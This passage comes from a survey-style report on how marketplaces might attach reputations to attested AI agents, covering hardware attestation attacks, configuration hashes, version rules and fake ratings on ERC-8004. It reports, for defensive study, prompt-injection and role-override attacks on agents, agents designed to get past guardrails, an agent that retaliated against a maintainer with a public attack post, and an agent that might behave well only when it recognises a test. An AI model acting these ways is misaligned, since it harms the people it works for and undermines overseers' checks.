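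| Milan key extraction, May 2026 | The root secret behind AMD's attestation keys | Full control of the host and its firmware | None | First step fixed in 2021; no action on the second |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel processors accepted old memory as current | One brief visit, then software | $159 in parts | Out of scope |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD's memory protections, by another route | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | A device such as a graphics card | Updates dated August 2026; server makers get theirs in December |

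Fabricked, Mior and DDRop cause a genuine chip to sign a false measurement, so the forger has to keep using that chip. TEE.fail and the Milan extraction remove the secret from the chip, which lets the forger sign reports anywhere. A firmware update can stop Fabricked on a given server, but a forger who has already extracted a secret still has it after an update.

### Checking one machine and talking to another

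Even genuine signatures can mislead a client if one machine answers the challenge and another handles the invoices. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this. It adds an attestation to the connection setup in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The attestation contains data specific to that connection, so in principle nobody can reuse it on another.

Researchers at TU Dresden analysed the protocol with formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of a protocol against possible attacks. They examined seven methods of binding the attestation to the connection. According to SC Media UK, none prevented a relay attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. SC Media UK attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on what software a server runs instead of which server it is. The flaw affects systems including Meta's Private Processing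 for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. It is listed as CVE-2026-33697 and rated high severity.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but disputes the conclusion that confidential computing is broken, because the attack leaves the hardware's signatures intact. Van Lare recommends giving a machine secrets only after it has attested. Van Lare is a vice-president at Anjuna, whose product works that way, but the distinction between the hardware and the connection is sound, because the IETF can repair a protocol but nobody can repair the memory encryption in an Intel processor that has already shipped.

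If a tampered bookkeeper passes off a genuine one's attestation as its own and steals a payment, the misdirection leads the client to file the complaint under the genuine one's digest. Every honest operator who runs the genuine bookkeeper's model and configuration then shares the blame for software they never ran.

A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting only work that the agent has signed with a key named in its attestation. A machine in the middle could pass such work along but couldn't alter it, as long as the key stayed in the attested machine. TEE.fail is a reason to doubt that the key would stay there when the operator has the server at home.

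### What a stolen key does to a record

With a stolen attestation key, an operator can make any software appear to have any digest, and would naturally choose the one with the best record. This is worse than the theft of a seller's account, because a digest carries the history built up by every honest server running the same agent, rather than the history of a single seller. The better that record is, the more clients will entrust to anyone who presents the digest, though forging it is no harder.

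A forged report also defeats the dues imposed on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. After each theft, the forger can return the same day under a digest that already has a good reputation, and can switch to another once complaints have ruined that one. A forger could also claim a competitor's digest and misbehave on purpose to damage the competitor's reputation.

A forger who signs reports with a stolen attestation key can't easily hide which chip the key came from, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to an identifier for one processor. A marketplace that stores this identifier with each rating can limit the damage from a leaked key. Suppose the bookkeeper's forty good reviews came from five servers, eight from each, and the marketplace learns that one server's key has leaked. It can set aside the eight reviews from that server and keep the other thirty-two. If it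 had stored only the digest, it couldn't tell which eight to remove, and all forty would be doubtful.

A verifier also can't tell when forgeries began. A fresh nonce shows that a signature is recent, but not whether it was made by the chip or by someone with its extracted key. An owner who extracts the key from their own server leaves no break-in to discover, so every rating from that server is suspect, back to the first. Public disclosure dates do little to narrow the period. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, three months before the first fix and eight months before public disclosure. The firmware flaw behind the Milan extraction appeared in an AMD bulletin in 2021, so others had more than four years to find what Shen and Qin found.

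Deleting every rating from a compromised chip would create a new way to whitewash, because an operator with a bad record could leak their own key to have the complaints deleted along with the praise. Keeping the complaints would punish honest users of the digest for what a forger did under it. A marketplace could instead remove both complaints and praise from the digest's record and hold the complaints against the chip and, if known, its owner. Even then, an operator whose agent really did steal can blame a forger, and the marketplace may have no way to check.

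### Updates and revocation

Against Fabricked, a verifier can require the patched version. This needs no new trusted party, but the manufacturer has to write the update, the server maker has to distribute it and the operator has to install it. The verifier then has to turn away operators who haven't installed it, so honest operators may lose access for a while through no fault of their own. For Milan chips, requiring a minimum version doesn't stop a forger who has the root secret, because the forger can claim any version. A cautious marketplace might refuse the whole generation, which would shut out everyone who bought one of those chips.

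A manufacturer can revoke a compromised key by withdrawing its certificate, but only once somebody knows which key is compromised. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that somebody must first report the problem to the manufacturer, which may then take time to act. An operator who extracted a key in order to use it will not report it.

### Vouching for the place

Existing hardware can't be patched against the physical attacks, so most of the other responses try to establish that a server is somewhere an attacker can't physically reach it. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation, which covers the software, with a second report from a TPM security chip or a virtual equivalent, issued under a certificate from the cloud provider. Their design, built for Intel TDX on Google's cloud, links the two so that both must come from the same physical machine. If the link fails, the client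 is no worse off than with an ordinary attestation.

The design requires clients to trust the cloud provider again, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because they think a provider that tampered with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This is plausible when a large cloud company hosts a bookkeeping agent. A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, relies on witnesses instead of a TPM, so clients have to trust the witnesses.

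Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are simpler. The owner of a server signs a certificate over an identifier that also appears in the processor's attestation, and the verifier checks that the two match. Any hosting company can issue one. But in the bookkeeping case the owner may be the operator, whose signature shows who controls the server but not whether they have tampered with it. The signature could still help identify who to hold responsible.

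The identifier changes when the owner resets the machine, which invalidates old endorsements. This is useful for a list of approved servers, because a reset server has to apply again. But an operator could easily escape a list of banned servers that used the same identifier, since resetting the machine would clear its record as easily as relaunching an agent gives the operator a new name.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends the idea to other manufacturers' chips. An organisation such as a cloud company or a bank signs certificates for the processors it manages, and can withdraw them without waiting for the manufacturer. The check rejects a report relayed from another machine, because the identifiers don't match, and one signed with a key stolen from a machine outside the organisation. It took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds Sakurai cites for the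 kind of TPM report that Rezabek and colleagues use. Sakurai suggests that the same check could reduce diversion in attested TLS, because the client would learn whose machine had responded.

TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation guards its premises and buys untampered hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways this can fail, including technicians with access to the racks and interposers planted during delivery. Guarding the building also does not stop Fabricked or Mior, which an administrator could carry out without physical access, so a marketplace would need current firmware as well as an endorsement.

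### Admitting only known data centres

Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, which is to accept only individual processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects have begun to build such lists. Whoever keeps the list decides who may take part, and so has the same role as Douceur's identity-issuing authority.

Recognising a known data centre from an attestation is also hard. When the Ritual employee wrote the post, an attestation from an Intel machine in Google's cloud carried no signature from Google. Google publishes the firmware it uses, so the employee could start that firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, but the processor there measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and evidence about the customer's system has to come through that layer. Amazon's Nitro signs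 everything with Amazon's key, so its attestations are simple to check but depend entirely on trusting Amazon.

The post also describes a defence that needs no guards, in which several independent operators run the same job and one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. This is difficult with a language model for the same reason replay is, because honest runs can differ. It would also mean showing the firm's invoices to several strangers.

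None of this helps someone who runs an honest bookkeeping agent on a server at home. The firmware may be current and the measurements accurate, but no organisation with a guarded building will sign for the machine, and the marketplace has no more reason to trust the owner's signature than a thief's. The owner could move the agent to a rented server in an approved data centre. Or the marketplace could accept the home server's attestation with a low limit on payments, but the agent would then be held to a newcomer's limit for as long as it stayed there.

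## Which parts of an agent a reputation should be attached to

Suppose the bookkeeping agent runs on a machine whose attestation the marketplace accepts. The marketplace then has reliable hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the tools and whatever else it had the machine measure. It still has to choose which of these hashes to file reviews and complaints under, and the operator may change some of the underlying parts every week.

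### Combining the hashes into one digest

A single hash of all the files would identify the agent, but any edit would make it look like a completely different one. A hash tree keeps the parts apart. The marketplace hashes each part separately and then combines the hashes, as Tinfoil's tool does with blocks of weights. For the bookkeeper, two steps are enough:

configuration hash = hash(prompt hash ‖ tools hash ‖ sampling hash ‖ code hash)

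agent digest = hash(weights hash ‖ configuration hash ‖ runtime hash)

Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to pay invoices from approved suppliers, and the operator changes "approved" to "all".

| Hash | What it covers | After the one-word change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's learned numbers | Same |
| Prompt | The standing instructions | Different |
| Tools | The list of tools and their code | Same |
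| Sampling | Settings such as how random the answers are | Same |
| Code | The program around the model | Same |
| Configuration | The four hashes above, from prompt to code | Different |
| Runtime | Firmware, operating system and model-serving software | Same |
| Agent digest | Everything | Different |

If an agent's prompt changed, a marketplace that stored only the agent digest would treat it as a new agent. If the marketplace also stored the other hashes, it could tell that the model, tools and code were the same and only the prompt was new. It could confirm this without reading the prompt, by recombining the hashes and checking that they give the new digest.

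The marketplace can therefore keep records at several levels. A client looking at the edited bookkeeper would find no reviews under its digest, forty for the same model, tools and code with an earlier prompt, and perhaps thousands for the same model across all jobs. The client shouldn't add these counts together, because the thousands include the forty. This tree has no branch for "same model, tools and code", but a marketplace that stores every hash with each rating can later group ratings by any combination of hashes.

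The tree also makes whitewashing harder. If the operator changes one word of the prompt after the theft, the agent gets a new digest with no complaints against it, but the original complaint remains under the weights hash. Whether that complaint should count against other businesses that run the same weights is a separate question.

A hash shows that something changed, but not how much. Correcting a spelling mistake changes the prompt hash as completely as replacing "approved" with "all". Saving the same weights in another file format also changes their hash, so the marketplace has to specify which format to use.

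### Model family, version, wrapper and operator

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reputation system for people and agents that contribute code to open-source projects. The system is meant to distinguish at least the model family, the deployed version, the wrapper (the agent software around the model) and the operator. Without these distinctions, a system might blame the bookkeeper's operator, however careful, for the mistakes of a badly written wrapper bought from somebody else. It might also treat several versions of a fast-changing agent as one agent that behaves consistently.

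In one of their cases, a maintainer rejected code from an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. Blame can be hard to assign in such a case because the model may have been prone to retaliate, the wrapper may have given it too much freedom, or the operator may have told it to write the post. Kalu and colleagues conclude that maintainers may need evidence about both the agent and its operator.

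These parts also last for different lengths of time. In *AI Identity*'s classification, a model's identity is stable until somebody retrains it, a configured agent's may last for one session or task, and a running process is even shorter-lived. A record needs time to accumulate, so one kept for a single running process would rarely contain enough to be useful. The weights last longest, but identifying them reveals the least about what this particular bookkeeper was told to do.

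### An experiment with swapped models and altered prompts

Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps its identity but somebody changes what is behind it. They simulated eight university-like organisations, each with five agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid. They tried 14 attacks, each in five wordings, on five models, and ran every combination three times. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Four of the judges were also models being tested, although the panel agreed on 96% of its votes.

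The defences had four layers. The first two checked the agent's signing key and its certificate, and the third compared its model, one of its tools and its system prompt with approved versions. The fourth restricted what it could do with its tools. With all four, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the deciding comparison and inferred the other values from how the checks work. On the eleven attacks they measured in full, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

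| Attack | Stopped without defences | Stopped with all four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Another model secretly replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces a tool | 79% | 100% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| A message tells the agent to override its role | 44% | 67% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

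The last three attacks leave the model, tool and prompt unchanged, so the comparison cannot detect them. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, and the apparent gain from 44% to 67% is 23 points, within that range.

The swapped model is the most relevant case for reputation. The replacement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap. The agent's key and certificate were still valid. A marketplace that filed reviews under the key would have credited GPT-3.5 Turbo with the reviews of the model it replaced.

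The perfect scores need careful interpretation, because the checks were comparisons inside the simulation rather than hardware-signed reports, and nobody lied about which model was running. A program can easily refuse a model once it knows the model is unapproved. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could supply false values. The experiment shows why a marketplace would want to know an agent's model and prompt, but the marketplace would still need hardware to make that information trustworthy.

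It also shows why a record of the configuration is not enough by itself. Without defences, the agents resisted hidden instructions in 93% of trials on one model and in none on two others. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are far behind current models, so the rates may be out of date. Even so, a bookkeeping agent with a well-tested prompt could become much easier to trick when its operator changes the model.

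### Connecting the software to a person

None of the hashes in the tree identifies the operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats linking an agent to the legal identity of a person or company as a separate task from certifying the agent's behaviour. It argues that the link can help even when that person or company is not fully responsible for the agent's actions.

Binding Agent ID, or BAID, combines the user and the software in one identifier. In the design by Lin and colleagues, users first prove that they are real people or organisations, using a zero-knowledge proof that keeps their names private. A blockchain program then lists each user's agents. An agent's entry contains a hash of its program, a hash of its profile, the user's ID and a readable name. The profile includes a numerical template of the user's face, which the agent compares with a fresh camera image before sensitive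 operations.

Zhang and colleagues give a version of the identifier as a formula:

agent ID = hash(program commitment ‖ configuration hash ‖ user ID ‖ salt)

The program commitment serves the same purpose as a hash of the agent's code. The configuration can include hashes of the weights and prompt template, the tool permissions and a safety policy. The salt is a random value that prevents outsiders from guessing the contents by hashing likely candidates.

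An operator can whitewash an agent's reputation by changing only the salt, which gives the identical agent an unrelated ID. To prevent this, a marketplace would have to file the record under the hashes inside the ID, or refuse a new salt for an agent already on record. Because the ID also includes the user ID, identical bookkeepers at two firms have different IDs, so neither automatically benefits from the other's reviews or suffers from its complaints.

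BAID also keeps a version history. Each update produces a new commitment from the old one:

new commitment = hash(old commitment ‖ update digest ‖ signature)

The user or operator signs the update digest, which describes the change. Because every commitment depends on the one before, the operator can't remove the version that stole the money without changing all the later commitments. But the operator can abandon the chain and register a new agent. On Lin and colleagues' test blockchain, registration used about four times as much paid computation as an update, which would do little to deter a thief.

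The user ID is the main obstacle to escaping a bad reputation by replacing an agent, because the new agent's chain leads back to the same user. This works only if the identity check gives each person or company a single ID, as with the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed. The marketplace also has to check the user's retired agents. Lin and colleagues' design removes a retired agent from the user's current list but keeps its audit trail.

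### Common formats for the evidence

A marketplace that accepts agents from many operators needs the hashes in a common format. The IETF's general format for attestations, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), has no fields for AI models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes some. It is an individual draft by an engineer at Huawei and expired in August 2026.

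Its fields include:

- the model's name, and a hash of its weights and architecture
- an identifier for the training data
- a hash of the policy on what inputs the model may receive
- the agent's owner, its capabilities and the services it may call
- a reference to a list of the other software it depends on

Messous leaves system prompts and tools for possible later work, so the bookkeeper could produce the same values before and after its operator changed "approved" to "all" in its system prompt.

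The draft is more helpful for agents with several models. Suppose the bookkeeper uses one model to read scanned invoices and another to decide what to pay. Each model gets its own entry inside the agent's entry, and different owners can sign different entries. If one entry fails its check, the verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy explicitly allows partial trust. When a provider keeps a model's weights private, the entry can give the model's name, and the verifier checks that name against a statement from the provider. The weights part of the record is then only as reliable as that statement.

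TRACE is a newer specification with more industry support. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over its governance. The example in *TRACE v0.1* happens to be for an agent that processes payments. It records:

- the model's provider, name, version and weights hash
- the type of hardware and its measurement of the software
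- a hash of the policy in force, and whether the system enforced it
- how confidential the data was
- a hash of the log of tool calls, and the number of calls
- where the software was built
- the verifier's verdict
- a public key and a link to an entry in a public log

The example names Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not release. An operator's machine could not have hashed them, so Anthropic would have to supply the hash. There is also no separate field for the system prompt or sampling settings.

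Infosecurity Magazine (2026) compares a TRACE record to a tamper-resistant receipt. Like a receipt, the record describes a single event, so two runs of the same bookkeeper would produce different records. A marketplace would therefore have to build an agent digest from the fields that stay the same between runs, such as the model and the policy, rather than hash the whole record. It would keep the other fields as evidence for a particular review. After the theft, the log hash would let the firm check whether the operator had altered the log of tool calls. But if the operator had deleted the log, the firm would learn little more than how many calls the agent had made.

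### Proving one part and hiding the rest

Some operators will not want to reveal their prompts or code, even to a verifier. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests only the guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers and sometimes its tool calls. The guardrail sits in a public wrapper program, which the TEE measures when the wrapper starts. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent and passes everything through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer.

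Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's servers. In their tests, users could detect every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer. Answers took 25 to 38% longer to generate than on an ordinary server, and the attestation added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of about one cent, mainly because the protected area needs a lot of memory.

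The attestation proves that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the public code and design an agent that gets past the guardrail. If the agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to avoid the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

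Every agent with the same wrapper has the same measurement, which is a problem for reputation. If the bookkeeper used this system and its operator replaced the entire prompt, the measurement would not change. A record filed under that measurement would describe how agents behave behind the guardrail, which may help when choosing a guardrail but is of little use for judging one bookkeeper.

The wrapper could narrow this gap without exposing the agent by hashing the private part as it loads and including the hash in the signed statement. Clients would then know whether the prompt was the same one the agent used when it was reviewed, although they still couldn't read it.

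### What a new version should inherit

Operators update agents frequently, often for good reasons such as patching a security flaw in the operating system. Such a patch changes the runtime hash and therefore the agent digest, so the marketplace needs a rule for what happens to the old record. It could let the new version start with no record, give it the whole record, or give it the record with less weight.

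| Rule | Operator installs a security patch | Operator edits the agent slightly after a theft | Operator switches to a worse model after forty good reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start afresh | Loses the good reviews | Escapes the complaint | Loses the good reviews |
| Inherit everything | Keeps the good reviews | Keeps the complaint | Keeps reviews that may no longer apply |
| Inherit at a discount | Keeps most of the good reviews | Keeps part of the complaint | Keeps some of the good reviews |

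Starting afresh is the worst of the three for a marketplace that also requires current firmware, because an honest operator would become a newcomer again after every patch. Full inheritance removes that penalty, but it rewards operators for swapping models.

A discount looks like a sensible compromise, but a uniform one has a loophole. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of every earlier rating by 0.8. After ten updates, an old rating counts for

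0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

of its original value. An operator could make ten trivial edits in an afternoon and reduce the complaint to about a tenth of a complaint.

One remedy is to discount praise but carry complaints forward in full. Ten edits would then shrink the forty good reviews to the equivalent of about four and leave the complaint as it was. This is hard on an operator who updates often, so the marketplace could use the hash tree to vary the discount according to what changed. It could apply no discount when only the runtime hash changes and the new one belongs to a known security patch, a moderate discount when the prompt changes, and a large one when the weights change. It could estimate suitable discounts by checking in its own history how well the ratings of one version predicted the ratings of the next.

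Carrying complaints forward in full is also unfair to an operator who has fixed the problem. The marketplace could let the new version earn back some trust by correctly handling test invoices like the one that went wrong. Passing these tests is reasonable evidence of a fix if the model had misread an account number, but weak evidence if somebody had built the agent to steal, since it could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

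An operator can avoid all of these rules by presenting the new version as an unrelated newcomer. The marketplace can then connect it to the old version only through unchanged weights, a verified user or a fingerprint.

### Whether an agent survives a change of model

How much to discount a reputation after a change of weights depends partly on what one takes an agent to be. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, argue that an agent can survive the replacement of its model. They define the agent as an identity, a memory and a body (its code, prompts, tools and policies), and treat the model, the software that runs it and the server as replaceable. Under this definition, the configuration in the hash tree would describe most of the agent, while the weights would be something it uses.

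Enoch is a system built on this principle. One installed agent kept its identity, memory, code version and task history after moving to another server and, separately, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. In another study, tasks went from Codex to a different system, Muse, and back. All five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs that stayed on one system.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that a change of model should cancel earlier evidence about an agent and require new tests. Clients can see what an agent claims to do but not how reliably it does it, and a provider can replace the model without telling them or changing the agent's description. Claims about reliability would also expire after a set time, such as thirty days, even if the model stayed the same. The proposal rests on economic theory and includes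 no new measurements.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because a record is used both to predict conduct and to hold somebody accountable for it. Zhao and Zhao show that an agent's tasks and memory can survive a change of model, but they say this does not establish that the agent will behave the same way. Mittal's rule is safer for prediction, at least until somebody measures how much behaviour changes after such a swap. Nguyen and Husain's results on hidden instructions are a reason to expect large differences on some tasks.

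Changing an agent's model should not erase accountability for what happened before the change. If the bookkeeper's operator changes the model the day after the theft, the firm is still owed its money, and the agent's memory may show where the money went. Cancelling the complaint because the weights are new would reward the operator for changing them. The marketplace could therefore stop using the forty reviews to predict how well the agent handles invoices, but still hold the unpaid debt against the operator and the continuing agent.

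Zhao and Zhao's idea of continuity is not enough to enforce that debt. Their system assumes that trusted people authorise each move and that the software follows their decisions. A dishonest operator could copy the agent's memory and code, call the result a new agent and deny the connection. Two copies of the same folder also contain the same identifier, so it cannot show which is the original.

### Agents that keep learning

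The updates discussed so far happen when an operator makes them, but an agent that learns from its work changes continually. The bookkeeper might note that one supplier always sends two copies of each invoice, and then handle the next pair differently. If the digest covered the agent's memory, every note would create a new agent, but if memory were left out, the record would omit one of the main reasons the agent's behaviour changes.

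These changes can be large. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA robot agent called ASPIRE, which writes new skills from its own experience and keeps those that pass tests. Its success rate on long tasks it had not seen rose from 4% to 31%. The skills are code, so a hash of the model's weights would not cover them.

Qin and colleagues write about robots that also update their weights in use, which makes a hash of the weights out of date after the first update. They propose hashing a fixed commitment instead, which sets out what the agent is for, what it must not do, which powers and skills it has, what kind of memory it keeps and who may change it. A monitor outside the model checks the effect of each action against the commitment. The agent can learn within those limits without changing its digest, but widening them requires the operator's signature and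 produces a new digest on a public record.

For the bookkeeper, the commitment might allow only payments to approved suppliers, up to a set limit. If the monitor worked, the agent could not have paid an unknown account, whatever it had learned. Qin and colleagues say that this protection depends on the monitor judging effects correctly, and that this is an unsolved problem for open-ended actions. Their evidence comes largely from systems they built.

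A digest of the commitment is more useful for setting permissions than for predicting performance. The bookkeeper could gradually get worse at matching invoices, or learn a false account number for an approved supplier from a forged letter, while its digest stayed the same. The marketplace would therefore have to give recent reviews more weight than old ones, even when no version number had changed.

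It could also ask for a chain of hashes over the agent's memory, like BAID's chain of versions. After a bad payment, the operator could produce the saved memories, and the hashes would show that nobody had rewritten them since they were saved. An investigator would still have to read them to find when the false account number first appeared.

A more restrictive solution is to reload the bookkeeper's memory from the same approved snapshot every morning. The digest would then be the same at the start of each day, so a client could compare one day's work with another's. But the agent would forget everything it had learned about the firm's suppliers the day before, unless the operator approved a new snapshot and accepted the new digest.

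## How ratings are collected and tied to an attested agent

A digest identifies an agent, but clients also want to know how the agent has behaved, which only earlier clients can tell them. If the marketplace let anyone post a review under any digest, the operator of a bookkeeping agent could praise its own agent, and a competitor could invent complaints about it, without either having hired it. The marketplace therefore needs evidence that each rating comes from a real job done by the attested agent.

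### From a job to a rating

A receipt that the agent and the client both sign could provide this evidence. The sequence below combines parts that existing designs use separately.

1. The client sends the bookkeeper's server a fresh nonce. The server returns an attestation that includes the agent's public key. The client checks it and computes the agent digest.
2. The agent and the client agree on the job, the price and what counts as success. Both sign these terms, together with the digest.
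3. The agent processes the invoices and signs a hash of its work with the key from the attestation.
4. The client pays, and both sign a receipt containing the digest, the hashes of the terms and the work, and a reference to the payment.
5. The client files a rating that refers to the receipt. The marketplace checks the signatures, makes sure that nobody has used the receipt before, and stores the rating under the digest.
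6. The next client requests a fresh attestation, computes the digest and looks up its ratings.

The signatures in step 2 let the client file a complaint based on the signed terms, even without a final receipt. This protects the client if the job goes badly, since an operator whose agent has stolen a payment, for example, has a strong incentive to withhold the receipt.

| What is missing | What can go wrong |
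|---|---|
| The client's check of the attestation | The operator can claim any digest, and the rating goes there |
| Signed terms before the job | The operator can block a complaint by refusing to sign afterwards |
| The attested key's signature on the work | Another machine can do the job, and the genuine agent gets the blame |
| The client's signature | The operator can misstate what the client asked for |
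| A limit of one rating per receipt | One job can produce a hundred ratings |
| The next client's fresh attestation | A tampered agent can borrow a good record |

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assessed 12 systems and standards for trade between agents. One criterion was whether a system limits the acceptance of work that fails the agreed conditions. None met it fully, seven met it under extra assumptions, and five did not meet it. Several of those five only authorise payments, and a payment does not show that the work was good.

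Sun and colleagues also point out that evidence has no effect unless later decisions depend on it. For example, a payment contract may record that work failed its check and release the money anyway. A marketplace with an optional field for receipts will still collect ratings without them.

### ERC-8004's three registries

*ERC-8004*, an Ethereum specification, has such an optional field. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. Many computers keep copies of a blockchain, so no single company can delete a bad review from it. The specification describes three registries.

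The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The number is a token, and its owner can transfer it or edit the file. Ratings belong to the token and stay with it when the owner replaces the model or sells the token, so a thief could buy a good reputation. An operator could add an agent digest to the token's metadata, but the registry would not check it against an attestation.

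The reputation registry stores each rating as a number with optional tags, such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file that can contain proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible and is marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund.

The rules on who may post a rating became looser over time. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had the agent authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the task. A later draft turned this into a signed permission with an expiry date and limited scores to between 0 and 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contract in use has neither rule. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operators can rate it, with almost any number.

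The signed permission would have kept out complaints from strangers. But an operator could have set it to expire before a client was likely to notice a theft, and could have authorised its own accounts to post praise.

The validation registry would record the results of attestation checks. An agent's owner asks a named validator to check a piece of work. The validator might re-run the job, check a zero-knowledge proof or verify a TEE attestation, and it then records a score from 0 to 100. In April 2026, this registry ran only on test networks while a working group finished the attestation procedure, according to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026). Xiong and colleagues found no deployment on the main networks they studied by 13 May. In July, 0G Labs (2026) still described the standard as a draft and had installed only the other two registries on its own network. Any launch since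 then is unconfirmed.

### What 155,300 ratings contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
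| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

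A new blockchain account needs money before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding and flagged groups with a common source. A common source is only circumstantial evidence of fake reviews, since one company could fund accounts for several genuine customers. But the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns, working through long lists of agents and repeating the same scores and tags. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

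Among agents that kept some valid ratings, flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BSC.

On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use, so the rest had no receipt for one to attach.

Even honest ratings would be hard to combine, because the value field holds star ratings, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenues. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme value can produce any score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

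(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but not the slower method of posting many perfect scores. Raising the average from m to τ then takes

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. If the bookkeeper's forty reviews averaged 80, forty more would raise it to 90, at a cost of about 11 cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median one needed only a single perfect rating to reach 90.

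Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average. A median withstands false ratings if they make up less than half of the total, so it would help on Ethereum. On BSC and Base, where flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the ratings, it would mostly reflect their fabricated scores.

The ratings may still contain some information. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that, in Ethereum data up to 9 June, more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations, though this does not show that either caused the other. Ratings remained highly concentrated as the registry grew. In December 2026, the analytics site behind ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* counted 912,753 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and about 92% of the rated agents had only one reviewer.

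### A thousand genuine reviewers

Attesting the bookkeeper would establish which agent each rating was about, but not whether the reviewer was independent. The bookkeeper's operator could start a thousand copies of a well-known purchasing agent, each in a genuine TEE, and instruct them to hire the bookkeeper and give it the highest rating. The bookkeeper would do a trivial job for each copy, and every attestation, payment, receipt and rating digest would be real.

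The operator is paying itself, so it loses only the transaction fees. Anduin, a payment-based rating system discussed below, uses an average fee of 1.7 cents for its estimates. At that rate, a thousand payments would cost $17. Requiring proof of payment therefore makes fake praise more expensive but still affordable.

The copies don't have to run at the same time. One machine can start a reviewer, post its rating, restart with a new key and do it again, as in Douceur's argument about tests at different times. The marketplace could limit the number of ratings from one processor, but the operator could then rent other machines by the hour. Attesting the reviewers' prompts would expose an instruction to give full marks, but the operator could put that instruction in a later message.

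### Limiting the influence of one model

One response is to stop treating copies of the same model as independent. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried this in multi-agent debate, where several agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers. It groups the agents by underlying model and caps each group's total influence. It also checks each answer for signs of error or manipulation, so an agent with an excellent history can still lose influence on the current question.

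In the tests, three of ten agents were malicious. Some gave the same wrong answer, some supported it with different arguments, and some behaved well until they had a good reputation. The tests covered 112 combinations of attack, model mix and choice of malicious agents for each set of tasks.

| Task, under attack | Best competing method | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 54.4% | 62.0% |
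| Python programming | 77.9% | 78.2% |
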